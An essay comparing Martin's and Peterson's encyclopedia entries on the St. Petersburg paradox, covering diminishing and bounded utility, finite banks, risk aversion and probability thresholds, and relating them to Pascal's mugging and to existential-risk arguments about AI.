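# The Stanford Encyclopedia Entry on the St. Petersburg Paradox: The Responses, the Objections and Pascal's Mugging

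## The game, the encyclopedia entry and Pascal's mugging

The St. Petersburg paradox is a problem in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when outcomes are uncertain. It concerns a coin-flipping game whose expected value is infinite, although few people would pay much to play it. Nicolaus Bernoulli, a Swiss mathematician, raised the problem in a 1713 letter. It has been a problem for the theory of rational choice ever since, because most decision theorists recommend the rule that gives the game this absurd price for ordinary choices under risk.

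The online Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has published two surveys of the problem under the same title. Robert Martin wrote the first, *The St. Petersburg Paradox* (1998), and Martin Peterson wrote its replacement, *The St. Petersburg Paradox* (2019). Both deal with the game and with standard decision theory. That theory's rule has since become central to a dispute in ethics over whether a tiny chance of affecting a vast outcome, such as the survival of humanity, should outweigh smaller but certain goods.

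### The game and its sum

Someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads. If that takes n flips, the player wins 2^n dollars, so heads on the first flip pays $2, heads on the second pays $4, and every further flip doubles the prize.

| Flips until heads | Probability | Prize ($) | Probability × prize | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 8 | 1 | 3 |
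| 10 | 1/1,024 | 1,024 | 1 | 10 |
| 40 | about 1 in 1.1 trillion | about 1.1 trillion | 1 | 40 |
| n | 1/2^n | 2^n | 1 | n |

To get the expected value of a gamble, one multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Here the prize doubles exactly as fast as the probability halves. Every row contributes 1, and the sum runs 1 + 1 + 1 + … without end. Name any price, and enough rows will exceed it, so the sum has no finite value. Yet half of all players win $2, and the chance of winning at most $4 is 3/4. No single prize is infinite either. Only the expectation is. (A coin that landed tails forever would pay nothing, and that has probability zero.)

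Dollars are a poor measure of a prize's worth to the winner, since an extra thousand means less to a millionaire than to someone poor. Decision theorists therefore use utility, a number for how good an outcome is for the agent, and expected utility, which is calculated like expected monetary value but with utilities in place of dollars. In the modern version of the game, the prize is 2^n units of utility, in whatever goods provide that much.

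Bernoulli's own version was more complicated. He asked the French mathematician Pierre Rémond de Montmort to imagine rolling a die until a six comes up, with prizes of 1, 2, 4, 8 coins and so on. The chance that the first six comes on roll n is 5^(n−1)/6^n, so each term of the expected value is 5/3 of the one before it. Montmort replied that such problems "have no difficulty", and according to Peterson he never did the calculation. Gabriel Cramér replaced the die with a coin in 1728. In 1738 Nicolaus's cousin Daniel Bernoulli published a paper on the problem in the journal of the Imperial Academy of Sciences in St. Petersburg, which gave the paradox its name.

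### Why it counts as a paradox

The philosopher Ian Hacking remarked in 1980 that "few of us would pay even $25 to enter such a game", and Martin reports that many commentators agree. A player who pays $25 comes out ahead only if the first four flips all land tails, which happens one time in 16. (Martin gives the chance as less than one in 25, which is too low.) But under the rule of maximizing expected value, a player should be willing to pay $25, or even $25 million.

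Strictly speaking nobody derives a contradiction here, as Peterson concedes. A rule that looks sound gives a verdict that looks absurd, and one could simply give up the rule or put up with the verdict. He therefore offers a sharper version, with prizes and price both in units of utility. It consists of three claims that cannot all be true:

1. The rational price for the game is higher than every finite amount.
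2. The buyer knows that the winnings will be finite.
3. Knowingly paying more for a thing than one will get from it is irrational.

The claim about finite winnings is the hardest to dispute, and most writers deny that the price is so high. Alan Hájek and Harris Nover are rare exceptions. Peterson supposes that they would reject the ban on knowingly overpaying.

How much this adds to the original puzzle depends on what it would mean to pay more than every finite amount. A player who pays a million units does not know that she will lose, because about one game in 524,000 pays more than that. She would know it only if she paid something worth more than every possible prize, and Peterson allows that there may be no such payment. Even then, an oddity remains, which he takes from Jeffrey Sanford Russell and Yoaav Isaacs. The game is worth more than any of its prizes but less than anything else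 worth more than every prize, so no bid is right. Sellers have the same problem, because one side of any sale gets a bad deal unless the game has a fair price.

### Two texts of one entry

Martin's text first appeared on 4 November 1998. His revision of 14 June 2001 changed little except to number the sections. On 17 June 2013 he published a large rewrite that credited the problem to Nicolaus Bernoulli instead of Daniel, shortened a long discussion of risk aversion, and added a section on what happens to average winnings over many plays.

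Peterson's text is newly written and does not build on Martin's. The philosophy portal Philosophie.ch, in its bibliography *Martin Peterson*, lists it in the encyclopedia's Fall 2019 edition and again in the Fall 2023 edition. The current version cites papers from 2021, so Peterson has updated it since it first came out. The two authors overlap less than one might expect:

| Response | Martin (2013) | Peterson |
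|---|---|---|
| Money has diminishing utility | Yes, with Daniel Bernoulli's logarithm | Yes, with Cramér's letters as well |
| Nobody could really offer the game | Yes | Yes |
| Utility has an upper limit | Yes | Yes, with the axioms behind it |
| Risk aversion | Yes | Only through Lara Buchak's weighting of probabilities |
| Ignore very small probabilities | No | Yes |
| Look at the average over many plays | Yes | Only for a related game, the Pasadena game |
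| Compare games by their differences | No | Yes |
| Accept the infinite value | Yes, and he leans towards it | Reported as a rare view |

Their conclusions differ too. Martin defends the standard theory. In 1998 he ended by calling the game "not a paradox after all", arguing that a theory of ideal choice need not account for the limits of real casinos and players. In 2013 he was more guarded, writing that the theory still implies that no entrance fee is too high and that we might "just try to accept the strange result". Peterson seems to doubt the theory. After discussing a family of related games that the expected-utility principle cannot rank, he asks whether an entirely different principle should replace it, but he does not propose one.

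Neither author mentions AI or Pascal's mugging. Other writers link the game to those debates through the rule that Martin defends and Peterson doubts.

### Pascal's mugging

Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that an infinite reward makes belief in God a good bet, however doubtful God's existence. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI risk, proposed a version without infinite stakes in *Pascal's Mugging*. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows stand for repeated exponentiation. 3↑3 is 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3^27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents 7.6 trillion threes high, and the fourth arrow repeats the three-arrow operation.

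The threat is very unlikely, but Yudkowsky argued that its probability is not small enough to offset the stakes. He was thinking of Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor, which gives a hypothesis a prior probability of 2^−L, where L is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A number like 3↑↑↑↑3 takes very little space to describe, so including it in the threat lowers the probability only slightly, and the stakes can grow far faster than the probability shrinks. He worried that if an AI were built to reason this way, tiny differences between tiny probabilities would override everything else in its calculations. He left the problem open, saying he would sooner question his own grasp of rationality than pay. In a later post, *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), he recast the threat as an offer to save the same number of lives.

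*Pascal's mugging*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), retells the problem as a story with smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun tries to persuade Pascal to hand over his wallet. He first promises money in return, but Pascal has a good defence, because the more the mugger promises, the less Pascal believes him. The mugger then claims magical powers, and asks how likely it is that he both has them and will keep any promise, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion, or 10^−16. He loses his defence by answering, because the probability is now fixed before the mugger has named the prize.

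The contents of the wallet are worth one happy day to Pascal, which the two agree to call 1 Util. A promise of 10 quadrillion extra happy days would then be a fair deal:

10^−16 × 10^16 − 1 = 0 Utils.

The mugger generously promises a hundred times as many:

10^−16 × 10^18 − 1 = 99 Utils.

Pascal finds no flaw in the arithmetic and hands over the wallet.

Pascal's mugging involves no infinite sum. The mugger insists that his powers are "strictly finite", and the case needs only one prize and one probability. Peterson's three claims do not arise either, since Pascal gives up one happy day and might, for all he knows, get vastly more. Still, the two cases are closely related. The fair deal is nearly identical to a single row of the St. Petersburg table. At n = 53, the game offers about one chance in 9 quadrillion of winning about 9 quadrillion units, and under the rule that chance is worth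 exactly 1 unit. The game's infinite price comes from adding up infinitely many such long shots, whereas the mugger sells one of them on favourable terms. A repair that only keeps the sum finite may therefore not help Pascal.

### The same sum with humanity at stake

Four years after the dialogue, Bostrom used the same kind of calculation in earnest in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He defines an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential, and he names machine intelligence as one likely source among several. He calculates that if a billion people can live on Earth at any one time for another billion years, the future holds at least 10^16 lives of normal length. Lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is then worth 10^16 × 10^−8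 = 10^8, or 100 million, lives in expectation.

Bostrom's larger estimate supposes that future minds will run mostly on computers, which gives at least 10^52 lives. Suppose this figure has only a 1 per cent chance of being right, and that someone can lower the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, which is 10^−20. The expected gain is

10^52 × 10^−2 × 10^−20 = 10^30 lives.

Bostrom gives the result as "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives". That is 10^20 lives, which is too low by a factor of ten billion. Because the error understates the value, it still follows from his premises that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk has a higher expected value than any ordinary good, such as saving a billion lives for certain. He adds in a footnote that extremely small chances raise unresolved issues.

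An AI priority argument applies this calculation to AI. It multiplies the estimated value that an AI catastrophe would destroy by how much some piece of work would reduce the probability of catastrophe, then compares the product with the good that the same money or effort would certainly do elsewhere. If the future is valuable enough, the product is larger even when the change in probability is tiny. The philosopher Christian Tarsney says such reasoning can have a "decidedly fanatical tinge", and his *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (2023) uses Bostrom's figures as its example.

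Tarsney also points out a difference from the mugging. Pascal will almost certainly not get the mugger's prize whatever he does, whereas humanity has a substantial chance of avoiding catastrophe and a substantial chance of not avoiding it (Bostrom calls estimates of 10 to 20 per cent existential risk this century fairly typical). A donor or researcher changes those odds very slightly, just as one vote slightly raises a candidate's already decent chances. So the small quantity in an AI priority argument is the change in probability, and the probability itself need not be small. Tarsney thinks that people who balk at one kind of case will balk at the other, but a rule against tiny probabilities may still treat the two quite differently.

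In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), Dylan Balfour tried to repair the mugger's argument. A stranger in a pub tells a descendant of Pascal that a secret organisation is preparing a plague that will end humanity. He says the brewery that makes the local ale also develops vaccines and is £2 short on its electricity bill, so buying him a pint would save the world. The descendant gives the plague a one in a billion chance and the brewery story one in a million. With Bostrom's 10^16 future lives at stake, the pint saves 10^−15 × 10^16 = 10 lives in expectation. The descendant objects that humanity is 99 per cent likely to die out later anyway, but that still leaves a tenth of a life. The stranger converts this into 200 days, though his own figure of 20,000 days to a life gives 2,000.

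The stranger then drops the plague story and argues that every action has some minute chance of causing a catastrophe. Even the choice of where to buy groceries does, since one route passes closer to a diplomatic building and Pascal might run over an envoy on the verge of a peace treaty. Pascal answers that one can invent an equally silly story about the other shop, so the risks should cancel. The stranger replies that they would have to cancel exactly, and nothing guarantees that. He is right, but Pascal still doesn't know which risk is larger, and without some evidence on that point he has no reason to change shops. Defenders of an AI priority argument likewise have to give grounds for thinking that the work they favour lowers the risk and does not raise it.

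Martin would leave the expected-utility sum unchanged and pay, but anyone who wants to turn down both the casino and the mugger has to change at least one of its three parts. The prizes can be smaller than they look, because nobody could pay them or because utility has a ceiling. Very low probabilities can be given less than their full weight, perhaps none. Or one can keep every prize and probability but compare gambles by something other than their totals.

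## Responses that limit the prizes: diminishing utility, finite resources and bounded utility

### Money and what it is worth

Cramer sent Nicolaus Bernoulli the coin version of the game in 1728, along with two answers to it. In the letter, which Richard Pulskamp translated in *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game* (2013), Cramer says the sum is infinite because mathematicians value money by its quantity, whereas sensible people value it by the use they can make of it.

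Cramér first supposed that no fortune above 2^24 coins, or about 17 million, gives more pleasure than 2^24 coins would. His prizes were 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, half the size of the standard ones, so the first 24 outcomes contribute 1/2 coin each and the rest add up to 1. The game is then worth 13 coins. He conceded that this was not quite right, because 100 million coins do give more pleasure than 10 million, though not ten times as much.

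In a postscript he tried the square root of the prize as a measure of its worth:

1/2 × √1 + 1/4 × √2 + 1/8 × √4 + … ≈ 1.71.

Each term is about 0.71 times the one before it, so the expected utility is finite, at about 1.71. The equivalent price is the amount of money whose square root is 1.71, which is about 2.9 coins. Peterson mistakenly gives 2.9 as the expected utility. With the standard prizes, the expected utility is 2.41 and the price is $5.83.

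Daniel Bernoulli reached a similar view independently. His 1738 paper, translated into English as *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1954), describes a very poor man with a lottery ticket that has equal chances of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing. Bernoulli thought this man would do well to sell it for 9,000 ducats, and that a rich man would be foolish not to buy it at that price. He proposed that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to the wealth one already has, which makes utility the logarithm of wealth.

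Martin simplifies this by taking the logarithm of the prize alone. The prize for n flips then has a utility of log(2^n), or n × log 2, and since the series 1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + … adds up to 2, the expected utility is

2 × log 2 = log 4.

So the game is worth $4. Bernoulli counted the player's whole fortune, so the price he calculated rises with the player's wealth. His prizes were half as large, and he valued the game at 2 ducats for someone who owns nothing, about 3 for someone with ten ducats, 4 for someone with a hundred and 6 for someone with a thousand.

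Martin reports that some critics think the logarithm is badly wrong because it makes an increase from $2 to $4 worth as much as an increase from $512 to $1,024. That objection applies to the simplified version, but for a player who already has $10,000, Bernoulli's formula makes the second increase worth more than 200 times as much as the first.

In 1732 Nicolaus told his cousin that the theory was "most ingenious" but did not address the problem, which was to find what one player fairly owes another, however much either enjoys money.

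The mathematician Karl Menger raised a more damaging objection in 1934. If utility grows slowly with money, one can make the prizes grow faster. In Martin's example against the logarithm, the prize for n flips is 10^(2^n) dollars, so the game pays $100, $10,000, $100 million, $10^16 and so on. The base-10 logarithms of these prizes are 2, 4, 8 and 16, so each prize again adds 1 to the expected utility, and the sum is infinite. Against Cramér's square root, prizes of 4^n dollars are enough. The same method works against any utility function without an upper limit, because for every n some amount of money is worth at least 2^n units. One can also skip the money and offer 2^n units of utility directly, as the modern game does. Diminishing utility therefore explains why people would pay little for Nicolaus's game, but the rule still gives these modified games infinite value. According to Martin,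 Menger concluded that only an upper limit on utility would prevent this.

### What a bank could pay

Nobody could pay the larger prizes. Suppose the bank has 2^m dollars and hands over everything when it owes more than that. The first m rows contribute 1 each, as before. In every later row the prize stays at 2^m while the probability goes on halving, so those rows together add

2^m × (1/2^(m+1) + 1/2^(m+2) + …) = 1,

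and the game is worth m + 1 dollars.

| Most the bank can pay | m | Value of the game |
|---|---|---|
| $32 | 5 | $6 |
| about $17 million | 24 | $25 |
| about $1.1 trillion | 40 | $41 |
| about $1.3 × 10^30 | 100 | $101 |

Doubling the bank's funds adds only a dollar. A bank with $17 million gives exactly the $25 that Hacking thought few people would pay, but Martin doubts that this explains the intuition, since it is unclear why people would have a bank of that size in mind. (He also puts a value of $25 on a game that stops after 25 flips and pays the 25-flip prize even if no heads has come up. That should be $26, because the top prize then has two ways of coming up.)

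The philosopher Richard Jeffrey thought that finite funds resolved the paradox. Anyone who offers the game, he wrote in 1983, is "a liar, for he is pretending to have an indefinitely large bank". Martin replies that a person can sincerely promise a lift to the airport while knowing that the car might break down. Casinos, too, offer games that could in principle run longer than anyone could play. He also points out that a truncated game has a finite price but is a different game, and the puzzle was about what the rule implies for the original.

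Peterson argues that the bank does not need infinite funds, since the winnings are always finite. It can flip the coin first and raise the money afterwards, or a central bank can issue a blank cheque. A run of 100 flips is possible, though, and no bank could raise the $1.3 × 10^30 prize. A central bank could print the sum, but Jeffrey had already argued that inflation would make such a prize nearly worthless.

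Peterson's better reply is to use prizes other than money. He imagines a player connected to Robert Nozick's Experience Machine, a hypothetical device that can produce any experience, and makes the prize an experience worth 2^n units. The economist Robert Aumann had suggested in 1977 that the prizes could be open-ended activities, such as entering a monastery or doing research that might have spectacular results. Jeffrey's objection about banks does not apply to such prizes, though it is unclear whether experiences can keep improving without limit.

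A similar worry is that a player may die before the coin lands heads. Peterson suggests replacing the coin flips with a single throw of a dart at a line from 0 to 1. The dart has a 1/2 chance of landing in the first half, a 1/4 chance in the next quarter, and so on, so the odds are the same as with the coin.

Models with an infinite expectation, or mean, can be useful in practice even though the world's money is finite. Chen and Wang (2024) observe in *Infinite-mean models in risk management* that such models often fit real losses better than models with a finite mean. They describe losses by a tail index α, where the chance of a loss above x falls roughly as 1/x^α. The mean is infinite when α is 1 or less. The St. Petersburg game has an α of 1, and the estimates they cite are around 0.7 for wind catastrophes and between 0.6 and 0.7 for nuclear accidents. Capping the losses makes the mean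 finite, but its value then depends on the cap. With an α of 0.7, raising a high cap tenfold roughly doubles the expected loss. None of this shows that any real gamble has an infinite expectation.

### Contagion

Suppose a player is nearly certain that Jeffrey is right, but thinks there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that the offer is genuine and every prize, however large, will be paid. Each row of the table is then worth at least a trillionth of a unit to her. Since there are infinitely many rows, the total is infinite. Peterson reports that Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson described the paradox as contagious in 2012, because any option with a nonzero chance of a genuine St. Petersburg game has infinite expected utility.

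The finite-resources response therefore needs the player to be completely certain that no one, by any means, could pay every prize in full, and good evidence that banks have limits doesn't justify that. Few people are entitled to so much certainty about anything, and someone who gives full payment a probability of exactly zero could never learn otherwise. Weaker doubts help only if they grow with the prize. If the player thought each prize half as likely to be paid as the one before, the expected value would be finite, but that leaves no probability for the hypothesis that every prize would be paid.

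Contagion also affects choices outside casinos. If one door has a one in a trillion chance of leading to a St. Petersburg game and another has an even chance, both doors have infinite expected value, so the rule of maximizing expected value gives no reason to prefer the second.

### A ceiling on utility

Bounded utility means that no outcome can be worth more than some finite amount. The game's expected utility is then finite, and so is that of every option that might contain the game. This stops contagion without any assumptions about banks. The economist Kenneth Arrow recommended bounded utility in 1970 on the ground that it "is needed to avoid" the paradox. Martin calls that sort of reason ad hoc and says it will persuade only someone who cannot bear the infinite result.

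Beckstead and Thomas (2023) give a better argument for a ceiling in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. They imagine two independent St. Petersburg games. Whatever prize the second game yields is finite, so a player who follows the rule would gladly swap it for a ticket to the first. The first game therefore seems better than the second, even though both offer the same prizes at the same odds. A ceiling removes the puzzle, because some of the possible prizes are then worth more than the ticket.

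Peterson reports a stronger claim, that the standard axioms of expected utility theory already entail an upper limit on utility. He traces this to the continuity axiom. If C is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as A, the axiom states that for some probability p, the agent is indifferent between getting B for certain and a lottery that gives C with probability p and A otherwise.

Let A be $1, B be $2 and C a prize of infinite value. Any chance of C, however small, makes a lottery between A and C better than $2. With no chance of C, the lottery is just $1, which is worse. So no value of p makes the agent indifferent between the lottery and $2, and an agent who satisfies the axiom cannot regard anything as infinitely valuable. Peterson concludes that "the utility function has to be bounded."

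Utilities can all be finite without having an upper bound, just as every whole number is finite but there is no largest one. Let A, B and C have utilities of 1, 2 and 10^100. The agent is indifferent between B and a gamble that gives C with probability p and A otherwise when p is 1/(10^100 − 1), which is tiny but not zero. The same calculation works for any finite C, so the axiom allows finite utilities that rise without limit.

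To derive a ceiling on utility, one has to substitute the St. Petersburg game for C. If utilities have no upper limit, someone can construct the game. If the game is also better than every version of it that stops early, it is better than any finite prize, and again no value of p works. So utilities must have a ceiling if the agent must rank gambles with infinitely many outcomes. Whether the agent must rank them depends on the axiom system.

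In the usual version of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory, the agent ranks lotteries with finitely many outcomes. Even if utility is unbounded, every such lottery has a finite expected utility and all the axioms hold, so Peterson's claim is wrong for this version. Fishburn (1970) treats the cases separately in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*. He derives expected utility for "simple" probability measures, those with finitely many outcomes, in one chapter and discusses bounded utilities two chapters later, along with more general measures.

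Peterson is right about Leonard Savage. Savage's theory derives both probabilities and utilities from an agent's preferences among "acts", which assign a consequence to every possible state of the world. The agent must rank all acts, including those with infinitely many consequences. Wakker (1993), in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*, recounts that Fishburn and Savage later discovered that the axioms imply bounded utility, which Savage had not foreseen. Arrow found the same for a similar system. Wakker thinks the problem comes from requiring a complete ranking. By relaxing that requirement and keeping Savage's other postulates, he proves a version of the theorem without a bound on utility.

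Savage's result is thus weak evidence that utility is bounded. Someone who doubts that all infinite gambles can be ranked will drop that requirement before accepting a bound. Anyone who prefers Savage's axioms because they rule out unbounded utility needs a separate reason to think utility is bounded. Otherwise, as the online essay *Utility need not be bounded* points out, the argument is circular.

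### Desires without a ceiling, and distant galaxies

Martin objects that some desires have no natural limit. A person with all the money she can use may still want her friends to be equally fortunate, then strangers, then more people to share her happiness, then more planets full of happy people. He grants that some people may have only a finite number of desires, each of which could be satisfied by some finite state, but he sees no reason to base the theory on such people.

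Martin's example works against a flat cap like Cramér's, where extra goods eventually add nothing. But utility can also keep rising towards a limit without reaching it. If x happy planets are worth x/(x + 1) units, each new planet makes things better and the total never reaches 1. Someone can therefore always want more and still have bounded utility. Her utility would be unbounded if she cared about each new planet as much as the first, and Martin's example may well describe such a person.

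The problem is worse in ethics, because it is hard to see why the ten-billionth life should matter less than the first. Beckstead and Thomas raise this objection to all the views they call timid, which sometimes reject any increase in a prize, however large, to avoid a tiny drop in its probability. If there is a limit to how good the world can be, the value of what we do depends on how close the world already is to that limit, and so on what has happened in places we can never reach. Greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty would count for almost nothing if enough good things had happened in remote galaxies long ago.

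They make this precise with a choice between two projects. One creates some number of good lives with a tiny probability. The other creates a trillion times as many, with a probability a trillion times greater. The second is obviously better. But suppose that in exactly the cases where it would succeed, a distant galaxy already contains as many good lives as the first project would create, enough to bring the world within a quadrillionth of the utility ceiling. Let p be the second project's chance of success and let the ceiling be 1 unit. The second project then adds at most p × 10^−15 to expected utility. The first succeeds only where the galaxy is empty, so it adds nearly p × 10^−12. The theory therefore favours the first project by a factor of about a thousand.

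A defender could reply that only goods we can influence should count. Beckstead and Thomas answer that this proposal has known problems, and that it is just as odd for a choice to depend so heavily on nearby goods that it doesn't affect.

They add two cases in which a ceiling on utility has strange implications even when distant galaxies play no part. In the first, a fair coin decides between a very long happy life and an hour of misery. If 10^10 happy years is already close enough to the ceiling, extending the happy life to 10^80 years would not be worth one extra second of misery if the coin lands the other way. The second case shows that a ceiling can still favor long shots. It is set in a utopia whose historians are almost sure that the past was just as good. A policy that benefits everyone if they are right may lose to one that benefits a few people only if the records are fake, because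 total utility is well below the ceiling only in that unlikely case.

An upper limit on utility also doesn't deal with threats. Yudkowsky's mugger threatened to kill people, and refusing him requires a limit on how bad things can be. Beckstead and Thomas find this lower limit harder to accept than an upper one, since each additional year of misery does not seem less bad than the last.

### The mugger's prize and the value of the future

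Suppose the universe can hold no more than 10^52 lives, the larger of Bostrom's two estimates, and count each life as one unit. The prize for 172 flips fits within that limit and the prize for 173 does not, so the St. Petersburg game is worth

172 + 10^52/2^172 ≈ 174 units.

The same limit does little to weaken the mugger's offer. Pascal settled on a probability of 10^−16 before he heard the offer, and nothing makes that probability shrink as the prize grows. A promise of 10^52 lives therefore has an expected value of 10^36 lives for him. The limit does rule out a number like 3↑↑↑↑3, but only if Pascal is certain that it applies to someone who claims powers from outside the Matrix. An AI priority argument avoids that difficulty because Bostrom's estimates of the future are already finite.

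A ceiling on utility removes the vast multiplier if it is low enough. Bostrom's calculation with his smaller estimate, 10^16 lives, hardly changes if the ceiling is far above the value of that many lives, while the future adds little if the ceiling is close to the value of the people now alive. The objection from distant galaxies also applies here, because on a view that counts the whole universe, human extinction would matter much less if life were flourishing elsewhere.

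The simplest low valuation counts only the people now alive, about 8 billion. Bostrom's example of lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point, which he valued at 100 million lives, then comes to

8 × 10^9 × 10^−8 = 80 lives.

That could still be an excellent use of money if the work is cheap, but we now have to compare its cost with that of other ways of saving 80 people. The same calculation gives less than a ten-billionth of a life for his smaller change of 10^−20.

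## Responses that give improbable prizes less weight: risk aversion and the neglect of small probabilities

The prize for 40 flips is about $1.1 trillion, but a player wins it only about once in 1.1 trillion games. Few people would let such an unlikely prize affect how much they pay to play, and several philosophers think those people are right. These philosophers leave the prizes unchanged but give the least likely ones less weight than the expected-utility rule does, or none.

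### Aversion to risk

The philosopher Paul Weirich proposed treating a gamble's risk as a reason against taking it, which gives the game a finite price. He thought a casino would fail to attract players with larger prizes, because these also add to the risk, so some number of birds in the hand is "worth more than any number of birds in the bush".

Martin discussed the appeal to risk aversion at length in 1998 and rejected it. He points out that some people like risk and play in casinos at worse than fair odds, so a general theory of rational choice can't assume that everyone dislikes long shots. He also thinks that larger prizes compensate for risk. Someone who won't pay $1 for a one-in-ten chance of $20 may well pay it for the same chance of $1,000, and in Martin's opinion anyone who would refuse at every prize "needs psychiatric help". The casino can then raise the prizes, as Menger did,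 until the sum is infinite again. Risking a great deal isn't always irrational either, since a person can reasonably keep her life savings in a sound bank despite a minute risk of losing them all.

These examples involve either a small stake or a good chance of winning, and an expensive St. Petersburg game has neither. Martin concedes that if a risk-averse person could stake her $100,000 savings on a one-in-a-million chance, "it seems rational to refuse, no matter how huge the prize". He attributes this intuition to the limits of our imagination, since the prize would have to be worth more than a million times her savings and nobody has a clear idea of such a good. If he is right, our intuitions about the far rows of the St. Petersburg table are no more reliable, and they support neither Weirich nor Martin.

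Lara Buchak's theory (2013) gives risk a more exact place. She leaves each outcome's utility as it is and adds a function r, which determines how much weight its probability gets. One example is r(p) = p². Peterson illustrates it with a one-in-eight chance of $8, where the player multiplies the gain by 1/64 instead of 1/8. If she squares the probability of each prize like this, the game is worth

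1/4 × 2 + 1/16 × 4 + 1/64 × 8 + … = 1.

That can't be right, because the smallest prize is 2.

Buchak's own formula, which Beckstead and Thomas set out, applies r to the chance of doing at least as well as a given prize. The player is certain to win at least 2 units, and she has a 1/2 chance of at least 4 and a 1/4 chance of at least 8. The squares are 1, 1/4 and 1/16, and the weight of each prize is the drop from one square to the next:

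3/4 × 2 + 3/16 × 4 + 3/64 × 8 + … = 3.

So the game is worth 3 units, but if the prizes are 4^n, every row adds 3 and the sum is infinite again. Buchak recognized this problem. Peterson says it commits her to ignoring some probabilities altogether, though Beckstead and Thomas report that she raised the idea without endorsing it. Her formula doesn't stop the mugger either. It turns Pascal's 10^−16 into 10^−32, so the mugger has to promise more than 10^32 happy days.

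### Ignoring the smallest probabilities

In 1714 Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested a simpler rule, that cases with a very small probability "must be neglected". He saw that someone would have to set a threshold for how small is small enough. Bradley Monton, who defended the rule in 2019, named it Nicolausian discounting. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, reports the thresholds of Monton and two eighteenth-century writers, the naturalist Buffon and the mathematician Condorcet.

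| Proposed by | Threshold | Basis | Price of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | A healthy man of 56 ignores the chance that he will die within a day | $13 |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | Nobody worries about the difference between the daily risks of death at 37 and at 47 | $17 |
| Monton | About 1 in 2 quadrillion | He treats 50 tails in a row as impossible | $50 |

Each prize that passes the threshold adds about $1, so the price is roughly the number of rows left. Hacking's $25 would need a threshold between one in 34 million and one in 67 million. A threshold keeps the price finite however fast the prizes grow, which Bernoulli's logarithm and Buchak's squares do not. Under all three thresholds, Bostrom's Pascal could also ignore the mugger's offer, because he gave the mugger one chance in 10 quadrillion. Monton's threshold would not exclude the offer from Balfour's stranger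 in the pub, because Pascal's descendant gave the stranger's story one chance in a quadrillion, which is just above it.

Buffon's mortality tables put the odds against a man of 56 dying within 24 hours at 10,189 to 1, a risk Buffon thought such a man ignores. Peterson objects that Buffon infers how people ought to reason from how they do reason. It is also doubtful that the man ignores the risk in general, since the daily chances add up to about 3.5 per cent over a year and he may well buy life insurance. Monton avoids Peterson's objection by letting each person choose a threshold, within reason. But then he can't criticise someone who reasonably chooses a lower one and pays the mugger.

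A shuffled pack of cards is a problem for all three. It has about 8 × 10^67 possible orders, each far less likely than one in 2 quadrillion, so under the rule we would ignore every one of them. Nicholas J. J. Smith (2014) avoids this by letting the threshold depend on the gamble. For every lottery, he holds, there is some positive probability ε such that the agent need not consider outcomes less likely than ε. This does not imply that a single ε works for every lottery. A single ε above one in a million, for example, would let an agent ignore half a million separate one-in-a-million chances, which together matter a great deal.

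Smith argues that no norm can require infinite precision. Decision theory already tells agents to ignore outcomes with a probability of zero, and he thinks a rule that names an exact number must allow some tolerance around it. Peterson replies that this permits players to ignore small probabilities but doesn't require them to, so someone who pays a fortune for the game still isn't irrational by Smith's standard. To rule that out, Smith would have to show that players must be imprecise even when they know every probability exactly, as they do in this game. Smith's principle doesn't help Pascal either. The mugger offers one prize at one probability, so Pascal can satisfy the principle by choosing an ε below 10^−16 and still hand over his wallet.

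Yoaav Isaacs showed in 2016 that Smith's principle, combined with a consistency requirement that Smith accepts, sometimes leads an agent to take arbitrarily large risks for arbitrarily small rewards. Suppose an agent who uses Buffon's threshold is offered a cent each time she accepts a one-in-20,000 chance of death. She ignores the risk and accepts every time. Her chance of surviving 100,000 rounds, which would earn her $1,000, is 0.7 per cent. Smith and Monton replied that an agent should evaluate similar choices together. That solves this case, at least if she knows roughly how many rounds there will be.

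Beckstead and Thomas find a worse fault in the usual rule. Its recommendations depend on how finely one describes the outcomes. For example, ten more happy years could go in countless slightly different ways, so even if someone has an even chance of getting those years, each particular way has a probability below the threshold. Someone who lists the ways separately will ignore them all, although the even chance is obviously worth having.

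Their repair, tail discounting, ranks the outcomes by value and ignores those at both ends, except to break ties. With a threshold of one in 10,000, the agent removes the best outcomes up to a total probability of one in 10,000, does the same with the worst, and takes the expected value of the rest. Describing the outcomes more finely doesn't change the result, because it doesn't move them up or down the ranking. At this threshold, the St. Petersburg game is worth about $13.36. Formally, tail discounting is an extreme case of Buchak's theory, in which r stays almost at zero up to the threshold.

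### The devil's offers

Beckstead and Thomas don't think this repair is good enough, and their argument also applies to many other theories. In their example, a dying woman holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives her ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives her 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on.

| Trades accepted | Years of life on the ticket | Chance that it works |
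|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 37% |
| 9,205 | 10^9,205 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | Less than 1 in 10^21 |

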